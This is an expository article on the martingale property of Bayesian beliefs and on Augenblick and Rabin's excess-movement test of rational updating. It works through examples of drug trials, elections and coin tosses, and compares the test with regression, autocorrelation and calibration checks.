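# The martingale property of beliefs as a test of Bayesian updating

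## Why a Bayesian's expected posterior equals the prior

The martingale property of beliefs is a result in probability theory about people who update by Bayes' rule, the formula for adjusting a probability in the light of evidence. Such a person may be confident that tomorrow's news will change her mind, but she cannot expect it to change her mind in a particular direction. Her possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, average out to her present belief. A sequence with this feature is called a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game, where the expected fortune after the next round equals the current fortune. The result has several names in statistics and philosophy, and Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, trace it through work by Bruno de Finetti, Bas van Fraassen and Joseph Doob,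 who described learning as a fair game against nature.

Economists use the martingale property to test whether people are rational. An outsider rarely knows what evidence a forecaster or trader saw, or how they should have interpreted it, but can often see how their stated probabilities changed. If those changes are predictable, something has gone wrong, but it is harder to tell whether the person reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the evidence came about.

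### States, signals and Bayes' rule

A doctor is trying out a new drug. The drug either works or is useless, and which of these is true is the *state*, the fact she is uncertain about. Before the trial she gives each state a probability of 1/2, which is her *prior*. She then treats one patient, who recovers or does not. The outcome is a *signal*, a piece of evidence about the state. Patients on a working drug recover with probability 3/4 and patients on a useless one with probability 1/4, so the signal points to the right state three times in four. (The recovery rates come from an example in Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of lecture notes.)

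Bayes' rule gives the probability of the state after the signal, the *posterior*. It takes the probability that the drug works and the patient recovers, and divides it by the probability that the patient recovers at all:

P(works | recovers) = (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4

The same calculation for a patient who does not recover gives 1/4. A recovery multiplies the odds on the drug by three, and a failure divides them by three. Using odds is quicker when there are several patients.

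The actual chances of recovery in each state make up the *true signal process*. The probabilities the doctor assigns to states and signals together make up her *subjective model*. The two agree in the example so far, but she might use 3/4 and 1/4 when patients recover at other rates. If she gives the real rates no weight, her model is *misspecified*. Bayes' rule uses only the subjective model.

### The proof, for one signal and for many

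Before the trial the doctor thinks a recovery has probability 1/2. Her expected posterior is therefore 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2, the same as her prior. The symmetry of the numbers has nothing to do with it. For any state θ and any list of possible signals s,

Σ P(s) × P(θ | s) = Σ P(θ and s) = P(θ)

where the sums run over all the signals. Each posterior is a joint probability divided by P(s), so weighting it by P(s) cancels the division. What remains is a sum over all the ways in which θ can occur, one for each signal, and that sum is the probability of θ. Liang gets there in one line from the law of iterated expectations, with the gloss that anyone who expects to change her mind might as well do it now. Metodiev and colleagues put the point in terms of redundancy: a person's predictions about future data already follow from her model, so dwelling on them cannot give her any information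 she lacked.

A person can still know which way her belief will *probably* move. Metodiev and colleagues consider two hypotheses about a repeated trial: either the chance of success is exactly 1/2, or it is unknown, with every value equally plausible. An analyst starts with even odds and sees five successes in a row, which raises the probability of the unknown-chance hypothesis to 16/19, or about 0.84. A sixth success, which has a probability of about 0.80, would raise it by about 0.06, to 0.90. A failure, which has a probability of about 0.20, would lower it by about 0.24, to 0.60. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel, so the expected posterior is still 0.84.

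The cancellation holds for probabilities but not for every way of expressing them. The doctor's odds on the drug start at 1 and move to 3 or 1/3, which average 5/3.

Suppose the doctor now treats a second patient. Her successive probabilities for the same event form a *belief stream*. Her probability is 9/10 after two recoveries, 1/2 after one recovery and one failure, and 1/10 after two failures. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) tabulate this case in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. The three end points have probabilities 5/16, 6/16 and 5/16, so their weighted average is 1/2. At every step along the way, her expected next probability also equals her current one. After one recovery, for example, her probability is 3/4 and she gives another recovery a probability of 5/8, so her expected next probability is 5/8 × 9/10 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/4.

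The reason is that today's posterior serves as tomorrow's prior, so the one-signal proof applies afresh at every date. Write π<sub>t</sub> for the belief at date t. The *martingale property* is then

E[π<sub>t+1</sub> | everything known at t] = π<sub>t</sub>

and by chaining such steps together, the expected belief at any later date equals the belief now. Augenblick and Rabin place no restrictions on the signals. They may be worthless for long stretches, depend on earlier signals, or carry news about how informative later ones will be. The argument also covers a person's expected value for a quantity, such as next year's inflation, as well as her probability for an event.

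A long trend in one stream of beliefs does not violate the martingale property. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who wins an election unless he commits a gaffe on one of the remaining days. Suppose the daily risk is such that he wins with probability 1/2. With a hundred days to go, an observer's belief that he will win rises from 0.5 to about 0.5035 if the first day passes without a gaffe, and drops to zero if he commits one, which has a probability of about 0.007. Half of all such streams rise in small steps from 0.5 to 1 without ever falling. Anyone who looked only at these streams would think the observer updates too slowly.

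The martingale property rules out something more specific: no feature of a person's past beliefs can help to predict her next change. Let f be any function of the stream so far, such as the size of the latest change or the distance of the belief from 1/2. Then

E[f(π<sub>0</sub>, …, π<sub>t</sub>) × (π<sub>t+1</sub> − π<sub>t</sub>)] = 0

This holds because, given any particular past, f is a fixed number and the expected change it multiplies is zero. The product therefore averages zero for each past, and so it averages zero over all of them. In the doctor's case, f could be her first change, which is +1/4 or −1/4. After a rise, her next change is +3/20 with probability 5/8 or −1/4 with probability 3/8, and these average zero. After a fall, the signs flip and the average is still zero, so on average her beliefs neither continue in the direction of the first change nor reverse it.

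Each choice of f gives a different test. Setting f to the latest change in belief tests for momentum or reversal. Setting it to 2π<sub>t</sub> − 1 tests for drift towards or away from 1/2, and Augenblick and Rabin's test of belief movement is based on this choice. The function can use anything the person knew at the time, but nothing she didn't know, because information she lacked, such as the eventual outcome, can predict how her beliefs will change even if she is Bayesian.

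### Which posteriors some signal can produce

The converse also holds. If a distribution of posteriors averages to the prior, some signal produces that distribution.

The idea comes from the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who in the 1960s studied repeated games in which one player knows the state and the other must infer it from the first player's moves. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) presents it as the "splitting lemma". In one of the paper's games, the informed player picks the top row of a table with probability 3/4 in one state and 1/4 in the other, then plays the chosen row in every round. The opponent's belief moves from 1/2 to 3/4 or 1/4, as the doctor's does, but here the informed player has chosen the signal to reveal exactly that much.

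Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes plausible* if its average equals the prior. In their leading example, a prosecutor and a judge both start with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if her posterior is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report its result honestly, and he wants her to convict as often as possible. Her posteriors must average 0.3, so she can convict at most 60 percent of the time. This happens when her posterior is 0.5 in those cases and zero in the rest: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

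The prosecutor designs the investigation by using Bayes' rule to work from the desired posteriors back to the signal probabilities. The probability of a signal in a given state must equal the desired posterior on that state, times how often that posterior should occur, divided by the prior on that state. For an incriminating report, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 if the defendant is innocent. So the investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows all this, updates correctly, and convicts 60 percent of defendants although only 30 percent are guilty.

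Similar results exist for beliefs that move continuously. *Embedding martingale diffusions as binary posteriors in sequential inference* (2026) takes a class of continuous martingales between 0 and 1 and constructs an explicit experiment for each one in which the exact Bayesian posterior follows that martingale.

Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that Bayes plausibility is the only restriction that Bayesian rationality places on the distribution of posteriors in their setting. This seriously limits what an analyst can detect from beliefs without seeing the signals. A doctor who reads a trial the wrong way round might lower her belief that a drug works from 1/2 to 1/4 after a recovery and raise it to 3/4 after a failure. If each result is equally likely, her posteriors still average to her prior, and a doctor who read the trial correctly would produce the same distribution. Metodiev and colleagues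 prove that if the average posterior within every possible group of outcomes must match the Bayesian belief given that group, then the updating rule must be Bayes' rule, except on events of probability zero. But checking this requires data on the outcomes. Augenblick and Rabin's partial remedy is to add the eventual truth to the end of each stream of beliefs. This would show that the doctor's drugs worked three times in four when she had said 1/4.

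### Three averages that are easy to confuse

The statement "the expected posterior equals the prior" does not specify whose expectation this is or what it averages over. It has at least three possible readings, which can give three different numbers for the same people.

The proof above concerns the *subjective average*, which weights each posterior by the probability that the person herself gave to the signal. The property always holds for this average because the weights and posteriors come from the same subjective model, which is all the cancellation requires. Even a doctor whose assumed recovery rates are very wrong expects her posterior to equal her prior on average.

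The expectation has to be her own, however. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* examines what one Bayesian should expect another's posterior to be when they disagree. Suppose a colleague accepts the doctor's recovery rates but puts the probability that the drug works at 0.8. His probability of a recovery is then 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.65, so he expects the doctor's posterior to be 0.65 × 3/4 + 0.35 × 1/4 = 0.575. He expects her to move towards his view while she expects no net movement, and both are applying Bayes' rule correctly.

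The *true-process average* uses the real frequencies of states and signals. Suppose the doctor tests a long series of different drugs on one patient each, starting from a prior of 1/2 every time. The average of her posteriors will converge to the true-process average. If half the drugs work and the recovery rates are as she believes, that average is 1/2. Now suppose half the drugs still work, but patients recover more often than she believes, 90% of the time on working drugs and 50% on useless ones. Then 70% of patients recover, and her average posterior is 0.7 × 3/4 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.6. Her beliefs rise by 0.1 on average, although she applies Bayes' rule correctly to her model. Because her model assigns the real rates zero probability, she will not learn them however many recoveries she sees.

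Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, calculate the average posterior using posteriors from the subjective process and weights from the objective one. In their example, a student's advisor accurately explains how her feedback relates to the quality of the research. The student only partly trusts the explanation and gives some weight to an alternative in which praise is rarer. Praise then arrives more often than the student expects, so the student's opinion of the research rises on average.

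The prior is part of the model too. Augenblick and Rabin assume that it matches the objective probability of the state, and they note that a person who starts with the wrong prior will, on average, move towards the right one. If eight in ten of the drugs that reach the doctor work, her colleague was right, and his figure of 0.575 is the average under the true process.

A wrong model can also go undetected at first. Suppose the signal is right only 60 percent of the time in either state, but the doctor believes it is right 75 percent of the time. Half of her patients recover, as she expects, and her average posterior after one patient is exactly 1/2. The error appears only with the second patient. Among drugs whose first patient recovered, the second recovers 52 percent of the time, not the 62.5 percent she expects, and her average belief in those drugs falls from 0.75 to about 0.71. A check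 on the overall mean would miss this error, which is why it matters that the martingale property holds after every possible past and for every function f.

The *one-state average* is taken over many people who face the same fact. Surveys and experiments often produce data of this kind. Suppose the drug works, and a thousand doctors each give it to one patient. About 750 of them see a recovery and move to 3/4, and the other 250 or so move to 1/4. The average posterior is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, so the average belief rises by 1/8 from the prior of 1/2, even though every doctor is a perfect Bayesian with a correct model. After each doctor treats a second patient, the average is 0.7. If the drug were useless, the averages would be 0.375 and 0.3. Averaging over the two states with equal weight gives 1/2 at each step.

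Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that this drift is general. For someone with an accurate view of how likely each signal is in each state, the average posterior on the true state is never below the prior, and it equals the prior only if the signal is uninformative. This happens because signals that favour a state occur more often when that state is the true one. The drift can be tiny, and beliefs can still move often in the wrong direction. In their example, Alice gives a probability of 0.1 to her die being loaded so that it shows five with probability 1/5. If it is loaded, a single throw has an 80 percent chance of showing another number and lowering her suspicion to about 0.096, but her average posterior still rises slightly, to 0.10064. Francetich and Kreps asked many colleagues in economics and statistics about the result,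 and none had known it, though it surprised none of them. A 1965 paper by I. J. Good credits a stronger version to Alan Turing.

Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, studies a large group of people in one fixed state. He points out that the familiar condition that the mean posterior equals the prior requires them to have correct beliefs about the distribution of signals, which is demanding in his setting. The thousand doctors know the right recovery rate for each kind of drug, but they do not know which kind they have, so they expect half of the patients to recover when three quarters actually do. An observer who took the gap between 0.625 and 0.5 as proof of irrationality would be faulting the doctors for not knowing which kind of drug they had. The observer needs a larger sample of drugs, with working and non-working ones in their natural proportions, rather than more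 doctors.

A test has to rely on the true-process average because recorded beliefs are responses to signals that actually occurred. The mean of these beliefs over many separate events estimates the average belief under the signals' true frequencies. The theorem guarantees only that the subjective average equals the prior, and a record of people's later beliefs does not show that average. An analyst could measure it directly by collecting *belief forecasts*, in which people state what they expect their later beliefs to be and how likely each one is. Without these forecasts, the analyst can infer the subjective average from the true-process average only by assuming that the subjective model, including the prior, matches the true signal process.

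The doctor whose posteriors averaged 0.6 fails such a test because her recovery rates are wrong. A second doctor might know the real rates, nine in ten and five in ten. Bayes' rule would take her to about 0.64 after a recovery and 0.17 after a failure. If careless arithmetic or wishful thinking took her to 3/4 and 1/4 instead, her recorded beliefs would match those of the first doctor, who updated correctly from the wrong rates.

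## The case that belief changes can be tested without knowing the signals

In the example that opens Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 draft, Abigail gives the Republicans a 35 percent chance of winning the next presidential election. Two revelations raise her estimate to 54 percent and then 78 percent, and an economic forecast lowers it to 44 percent. An outsider who does not know how this news should affect her beliefs cannot tell whether any single change was right, but Augenblick and Rabin think the outsider can still judge the pattern. Someone who is learning should, on average, become more certain as she changes her mind. Big swings that leave her as unsure as before should therefore be rare, and so should great confidence reached with hardly any swings. The journal version, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021), keeps this central claim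 and derives statistical tests from it that require a record of people's beliefs but no information about their signals.

### Why movement should match the fall in uncertainty

The *movement* of a belief stream is the sum of its squared changes. Abigail's three changes give 0.19² + 0.24² + 0.34², or about 0.21. The uncertainty of a belief π is π(1 − π), which is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with that probability. It peaks at 1/4 when the belief is 1/2 and falls to zero at certainty. *Uncertainty reduction* is the fall in uncertainty between two dates. Abigail's is about −0.02, because her final belief of 44 percent is closer to an even chance than her initial 35 percent. *Excess movement* is movement minus uncertainty reduction, and hers is about 0.23.

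For a Bayesian with a correct model, excess movement averages zero under any signal process. The proof takes one line of algebra and one use of the martingale property. For a single change from π<sub>t</sub> to π<sub>t+1</sub>,

(π<sub>t+1</sub> − π<sub>t</sub>)² − [π<sub>t</sub>(1 − π<sub>t</sub>) − π<sub>t+1</sub>(1 − π<sub>t+1</sub>)] = (2π<sub>t</sub> − 1)(π<sub>t</sub> − π<sub>t+1</sub>)

The left side is the movement minus the uncertainty reduction. Multiplying it out cancels the squares of π<sub>t+1</sub> and leaves the product on the right. The first factor of this product depends only on the current belief, so it is one of the functions f that cannot predict a Bayesian's next change. The product therefore averages zero after every possible past, and so does the sum of such products over any stretch of dates.

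The product on the right-hand side is positive when a belief above 1/2 falls or a belief below 1/2 rises, and negative when the belief moves the other way. If excess movement is positive on average, beliefs tend to move back towards 1/2, the point of greatest uncertainty.

The doctor with two patients and a correct model is one of Augenblick and Rabin's own examples. Her possible streams fall into two groups:

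| Patients | Probability | Beliefs | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same result twice | 5/8 | 1/2, 3/4, 9/10 or 1/2, 1/4, 1/10 | 0.085 | 0.160 | −0.075 |
| One recovery, one failure | 3/8 | 1/2, 3/4, 1/2 or 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.125 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Average | | | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

Movement and uncertainty reduction differ in every stream, but both average 1/10. Their averages also match at each step, at 1/16 for the first patient and 3/80 for the second.

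If the truth eventually comes out, the last belief is 0 or 1 and no uncertainty remains, so expected movement over the whole stream equals the starting uncertainty, π<sub>0</sub>(1 − π<sub>0</sub>). For example, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will land heads. Her prior is 1/4. If the first toss is tails, her belief drops to 0 and her movement is 1/16. If it is heads, her belief rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, and her movement is 5/16 either way. The average is 3/16, which equals 1/4 × 3/4. For the politician who might commit a gaffe, the starting belief is 1/2, so movement must average 1/4. Over a hundred days, total movement is about 0.003 in a winning campaign and averages just under 0.5 in a losing one, where a single gaffe drops the belief from at least 1/2 to 0.

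If movement were the sum of absolute changes instead of squared ones, a belief could cover any distance with near certainty by taking tiny steps up and down, so no amount of movement would be suspicious. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, also works if uncertainty is measured by Shannon entropy. The function f is then the log odds, which gives more weight to beliefs near 0 and 1. Augenblick and Rabin chose squares because economists know them and the formulas stay simple, and they don't claim that the choice is optimal. Mertens and Zamir had already noted the equality for streams that end in certainty, in a 1977 footnote. Augenblick and Rabin don't claim to have discovered it, and their contribution was to use it as a test of rationality.

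### What one stream can reveal

A Bayesian with a correct model cannot have large movement very often, because movement is never negative and has a known average. For a stream that starts from 1/2 and ends in certainty, that average is 1/4. If movement were above 5 more than 5 percent of the time, those cases alone would push the average above 0.05 × 5 = 1/4. An analyst who sees one such stream with movement above 5 can therefore reject, at the 5 percent level, the hypothesis that it came from a Bayesian with a correct model, without knowing anything about the signals.

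Movement reaches 5 only if a belief vacillates a lot, for example by swinging between 10 and 90 percent eight times. But the argument for that cutoff uses only the average movement, and further arguments lower it, one of them to 4. No single change can add more than 1 to movement, so a stream that ends above 4 must at some point have had a movement between 2 and 3. At most one stream in eight reaches 2, since otherwise the average would exceed 1/4. From there a stream needs more than 1 further unit to end above 4. A Bayesian's expected future movement is at most 1/4 whatever she now believes, so at most a quarter of these streams do so. That is at most 1/32 of all streams, or about 3 percent.

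In the 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin derive a cutoff of 2.69 from a separate argument that bounds the variance of movement, and a more complicated version of the argument above lowers the cutoff to 2.065. Four swings between 10 and 90 percent would exceed 2.065. Their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, but they have not proved it. All these cutoffs are meant to hold for every possible signal process, including the worst case. For a long run of signals like the doctor's, the 5 percent cutoff in their simulations is only about 0.65.

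Abigail's total movement is well within all of these limits. Suppose the election came right after the economic forecast. Her total movement would be about 0.40 if the Republicans lost and 0.52 if they won. Both figures are roughly twice the average of 0.23 implied by her prior of 35 percent, but the simplest cutoff for that prior is 4.55.

One stream of beliefs can sometimes be enough to reject Bayesian updating. Events to which a Bayesian gives a 5 percent chance should happen 5 percent of the time, so a single jump from 5 percent to certainty is evidence against Bayesian updating at the 5 percent level. The bounds on movement extend this reasoning to a long series of medium-sized changes, none of which would look odd alone.

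No similar cutoff exists for too little movement, because of cases like the politician's campaign. Dividing the campaign into more days makes the observer's steps during a winning campaign smaller, so total movement can be arbitrarily close to zero, even though half of all campaigns are won. If someone's belief goes from 1/2 to certainty with almost no movement, an analyst can always suppose that the person was watching a similar process.

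With enough streams, total movement also has a lower limit, though a loose one. For 200 independent streams that start from 1/2 and end in certainty, total movement averages 50 and lies between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95 percent of the time. For 20 streams, the average is 5 and the upper limit is 16.2, but there is still no lower limit.

### Testing many streams together

These limits are too cautious for most purposes. Augenblick and Rabin's main test instead uses the average of (2π<sub>t</sub> − 1)(π<sub>t</sub> − π<sub>t+1</sub>) over all recorded changes in belief. The analyst divides this average by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution, as in a standard test of whether a mean is zero. The changes can come from different people, events and signal processes, and the belief streams need not end in certainty. People who follow the same election share much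 of their news, so the standard error has to allow for changes that are correlated across people.

An average of 0.01 could be large or small, depending on how much there was to learn. Augenblick and Rabin therefore also report a normalized ratio, average movement divided by average uncertainty reduction, which should be 1 for Bayesians with correct models. They find a ratio of 1.2 among volunteer forecasters of world events, which means 20 percent more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justifies. The ratio has the same meaning whether people report their beliefs hourly or monthly. The frequency of reporting also doesn't bias the test, because a Bayesian's beliefs on every second day are still a martingale.

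The comparison with a normal distribution can be badly misleading when changes are tiny. An analyst who happened to study one winning campaign would have a hundred values, the first zero and the other ninety-nine negative. Using the standard calculation, the analyst would confidently reject Bayesian updating, although the observer had updated correctly. More observations would not help, because dividing the campaign into more days only adds more negative values.

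Augenblick and Rabin suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the total movement in the data should be at least 3. They based this on simulations of more than 300,000 mixtures of belief changes that a Bayesian could produce. A test at the 5 percent level should wrongly reject about 5 percent of samples. When they required a total movement of 3, the rate of wrong rejections stayed below 10 percent for 97 percent of the mixtures, compared with 73 percent of mixtures when they required only 0.5. The rule requires about a dozen resolved streams if they start from 1/2. It is a rough guide, and they say that some extreme mixtures still cause trouble at higher totals. For example, in their simulations with signals that are right 95 percent of the time, the test wrongly rejects Bayesian updating in 15 percent of samples of 30 streams, where total movement should average about 7.5. With 100 streams, the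 rate falls to 5 percent.

Errors in recording beliefs push the statistic upwards. Suppose each reported belief equals the true belief plus an error with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors are unrelated to the beliefs and to one another. The error in the current belief enters both factors of the product, so the product includes its square, and expected excess movement rises by 2σ² for every recorded change. In a simulation with twenty signals like the doctor's, the ratio rose from 1 to 1.02 when 95 percent of reports made at a true belief of 1/2 fell within about 5 percentage points of it, and to 1.08 when they fell within about 10. Rounding can move the ratio in either direction, and rounding to the nearest 5 percent gave ratios from 0.99 to 1.05, depending on signal strength.

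Augenblick and Rabin add that large random fluctuations may be real changes in a person's belief rather than recording errors. A person whose belief changes for no reason is not updating by Bayes' rule, and the test should detect this. An analyst cannot distinguish these changes from recording errors using the recorded beliefs alone.

### Biases that raise movement and biases that lower it

To see which mistakes the test would catch, Augenblick and Rabin use a simple model of faulty updating. A Bayesian multiplies her prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the signal, which is how much more probable the signal is in one state than in the other. A biased person raises each of these to a power first:

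posterior odds = (prior odds)<sup>α</sup> × (likelihood ratio)<sup>β</sup>

Bayes' rule has α = β = 1. An α below 1 is *base-rate neglect*, in which the person gives too little weight to what she already believed. An α above 1 is *confirmation bias*, in which she exaggerates her existing view. A β above 1 is *overreaction* to the signal, and a β below 1 is *underreaction*.

Take a person whose correct prior is 1/5 and who receives a signal that is right four times in five. The signal supports the state 32 percent of the time and counts against it 68 percent of the time. Augenblick and Rabin give the posteriors for each bias, and the expected posterior and excess movement follow from them:

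| Updating | Posterior after evidence against | Posterior after evidence for | Expected posterior | Expected excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1/17 | 1/2 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 1/2) | 1/9 | 2/3 | 0.289 | +0.053 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 1/65 | 4/5 | 0.266 | +0.040 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 1/65 | 1/5 | 0.074 | −0.075 |
| Underreaction (β = 1/2) | 1/9 | 1/3 | 0.182 | −0.011 |

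Base-rate neglect amounts to starting from a prior nearer 1/2, so both posteriors end up nearer 1/2 than they should. Confirmation bias pushes both away from 1/2. The effect of overreaction is less obvious, because the person goes too far in both directions. But someone at 1/5 has much more room to rise than to fall. Doubling the weight of the signal moves her posterior from 1/17 to 1/65 after one signal and from 1/2 to 4/5 after the other, so she overshoots much more when moving towards the middle. Underreaction has the opposite effect, which is small and disappears as β approaches zero, because a person who ignores signals never moves.

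For a single signal and a correct prior, these signs hold at every prior except 1/2 and for signals of any strength. Proofs are harder with many signals because a biased person's current belief already contains her past mistakes. Starting from a prior of 1/2, Augenblick and Rabin prove the results for overreaction and underreaction in full. Their proofs for the other two biases require a strong bias, with α above 2 for confirmation bias and α below about 0.28 for base-rate neglect when signals are right three times in four. Their simulations suggest that the signs usually hold for milder biases too.

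The size of the effect varies widely between biases. With twenty signals like the doctor's and the truth revealed at the end, the normalized ratio for overreaction and underreaction is almost the same as β, at 1.16 when β is 1.15 and 0.84 when β is 0.85. Base-rate neglect has a much stronger effect, with the ratio rising from 1.14 to 1.66 to 2.44 as α falls from 0.95 to 0.85 to 0.75. Confirmation bias has a weak effect, with the ratio falling from 0.92 at an α of 1.05 to 0.87 at 1.15, then rising to 0.90 at 1.25.

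Base-rate neglect has such a large effect because the excess movement builds up. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, study a model in which a person's beliefs reflect her most recent signals and are too moderate on average. Evidence for what she believes can even make her less confident. With α = 1/2, for example, a person at 90 percent has prior odds of 9, which she treats as 3. Supporting evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 then brings her to odds of 6, or 86 percent. Because she underweights her prior each time, her beliefs never settle, so her movement keeps growing with every signal while her uncertainty stops falling.

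The ratio alone cannot separate biases that push it in the same direction. A ratio of 1.14 fits mild base-rate neglect, with α at 0.95, about as well as it fits overreaction with β a little under 1.15. Compared with the beliefs of a Bayesian who saw the same signals, overreaction produces more movement and more certainty, whereas base-rate neglect eventually produces more movement but less certainty. However, an analyst would need to know the signals and what they meant to make that comparison, and the test was designed to work without that information.

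### How other tests of the martingale property compare

Any function of past beliefs gives a valid test, so the choice of 2π<sub>t</sub> − 1 needs some justification. The nearest alternative is to regress each change in belief on the current belief. For Bayesians with correct models, both the slope and the intercept should be zero. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise. Excess movement measures much the same thing. When the average change in the data is zero, it equals −2 times the slope times the variance of current beliefs. Augenblick and Lazarus (2022) point out in *Restrictions on Asset-Price Movements Under Rational Expectations* that their version of the movement test can also reject when beliefs don't change on average, if upward revisions of low beliefs cancel downward revisions of high ones.

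The two methods can disagree because a regression estimates the point that beliefs return to, while the movement test fixes it at 1/2. If a group's beliefs keep drifting back to 20 percent and mostly lie between 20 and 50 percent, the regression would show a clear negative slope. Excess movement would be negative, since most of these beliefs are drifting away from 1/2, and an analyst might attribute it to underreaction or confirmation bias. A regression is safer if the analyst doesn't know where beliefs are heading. Fixing the point at 1/2 gives the test more power to detect biases that pull beliefs towards or away from 1/2, and it makes the ratio possible.

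Most tests of the martingale property use autocorrelation instead, and ask whether the latest change predicts the next one. This suits someone who overreacts to news and corrects herself at the next date. The four biases above produce autocorrelation only indirectly, because a belief above 1/2 has usually risen recently. An autocorrelation test also requires a decision about how long one period is, and there may be no sensible answer if people report whenever they like. The usual versions also work poorly on beliefs because beliefs change less as they approach certainty. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated 100 Bayesian streams at a time, a plain correlation test wrongly rejected the martingale property in 67 percent of samples, and two standard tests that combine several past changes did so in every sample.

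Corrected autocorrelation tests don't have this fault, and Augenblick and Rabin compared their own test with these. They simulated sets of 100 streams, each with up to 100 signals that were right three times in four, and counted how often each test rejected at the 5 percent level:

| Simulated error | Excess movement | Autocorrelation (latest change) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreaction (β = 0.85) | 63% | 14% | 8% |
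| Overreaction (β = 1.2) | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.95) | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Confirmation bias (α = 1.2) | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Prior of 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The movement test does far better on all four biases. With only ten streams, though, it usually misses errors of this size, detecting confirmation bias 38 percent of the time and each of the other three no more than 13 percent of the time. The comparison also favours the movement test by design, because all four biases push beliefs towards or away from 1/2. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests would be better at detecting other errors. For example, the average change would more easily detect a person who always drifts towards the outcome she hopes for.

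Calibration, another familiar check, tests whether events given an 80 percent chance happen 80 percent of the time. A doctor who remembers only her latest patient can pass it. She puts the chance that a drug works at 3/4 after every recovery and 1/4 after every failure, and she is perfectly calibrated, because three quarters of the drugs whose latest patient recovered do work. Yet after ten patients her average movement is about 0.91, while her uncertainty has fallen by only 1/16. Calibration misses this because it compares each belief with the outcome, not with the other beliefs in the stream.

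Augenblick and Rabin also object on more theoretical grounds that the standard tests ignore the size of changes. A test for stock prices should not depend on whether the prices are in dollars or cents, but a change of 0.99 in a probability differs in meaning from a change of 0.0099. They prove that if the changes in any belief stream are shrunk enough, the resulting stream is nearly certain to occur under some signal process. So a test that gives the same result for a stream and its shrunken copy will, if it ever rejects any stream, also reject streams that a Bayesian would almost always produce. Their own test excludes such data by requiring total movement of at least 3.

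### Errors the test misses

When a belief is 1/2, the factor 2π<sub>t</sub> − 1 is zero, so excess movement is zero whatever happens next. If everyone in a data set started at 1/2 and moved to 3/4, the martingale property would fail, but the test would not detect it. This matters for experiments, which often start people at even odds and give them one signal. Adding the eventual truth to the end of each belief stream partly solves the problem, because the test then also covers the change from the belief after the signal to the truth.

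The test also doesn't detect when people ignore signals. A person who skips every second news report, or who cannot tell two kinds of report apart, has the beliefs of a Bayesian with less information, and those beliefs are a martingale. Augenblick and Rabin regard this as partly an advantage, since nobody can read everything. It is less desirable when the person chose to ignore obvious evidence.

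The test's most serious gap is that it can miss beliefs that would be right for a different signal process. The doctor who reads her trial the wrong way round passes as long as nobody checks the outcomes. She fails badly once the truth is added to her streams. With one patient per drug, her movement averages 1/2, compared with an uncertainty reduction of 1/4. But someone who ignored her patients and based her beliefs on other, equally good evidence about the same drugs would pass even with the outcomes added.

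Opposite errors can also cancel when an analyst pools the data, and the same people may make both. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, find that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Pooling these responses could produce a ratio of 1 even if people never update correctly. Splitting the data by date or type of event helps if it also separates the weak signals from the strong ones.

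### The prior has to be right

Augenblick and Rabin say that their result holds for any signal process, so the analyst does not have to know the process, though the person whose beliefs she studies does. In *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, Augenblick and Lazarus (2023) say it is sufficient for the person to have a correct prior and to update by Bayes' rule according to the true signal process. They add that the test needs only the weaker condition that beliefs are a martingale under the true probabilities, which can hold even if the person ignores some signals.

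The doctor who believes her signals are right 75 percent of the time, when they are right only 60 percent of the time, does not satisfy even this weaker condition. Over two patients, her movement averages 0.104 and her uncertainty reduction 0.083, a ratio of about 1.25. In the model of biases, she is an overreactor with a β of about 2.7, because raising the true likelihood ratio of 1.5 to that power gives the 3 that she uses. Augenblick and Rabin also describe overreaction this way in their proof, where they work out how accurate the person must perceive the signal to be.

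A wrong prior can have the same effect even if the person understands the signals perfectly. Suppose the woman watching two coin tosses starts with a probability of 1/2 for two heads, when the objective probability is 1/4. She knows how likely each toss result is if the pair is heads-heads and if it isn't, and she applies Bayes' rule. Her belief rises to 3/4 if the first toss is heads and falls to zero if it is tails. Her movement is 1/4 if the first toss is tails, which happens half the time. It is 1/8 after two heads and 5/8 after a head and then a tail, each of which happens a quarter of the time. Her average movement is 5/16 and her starting uncertainty is 1/4, so her ratio is also 1.25.

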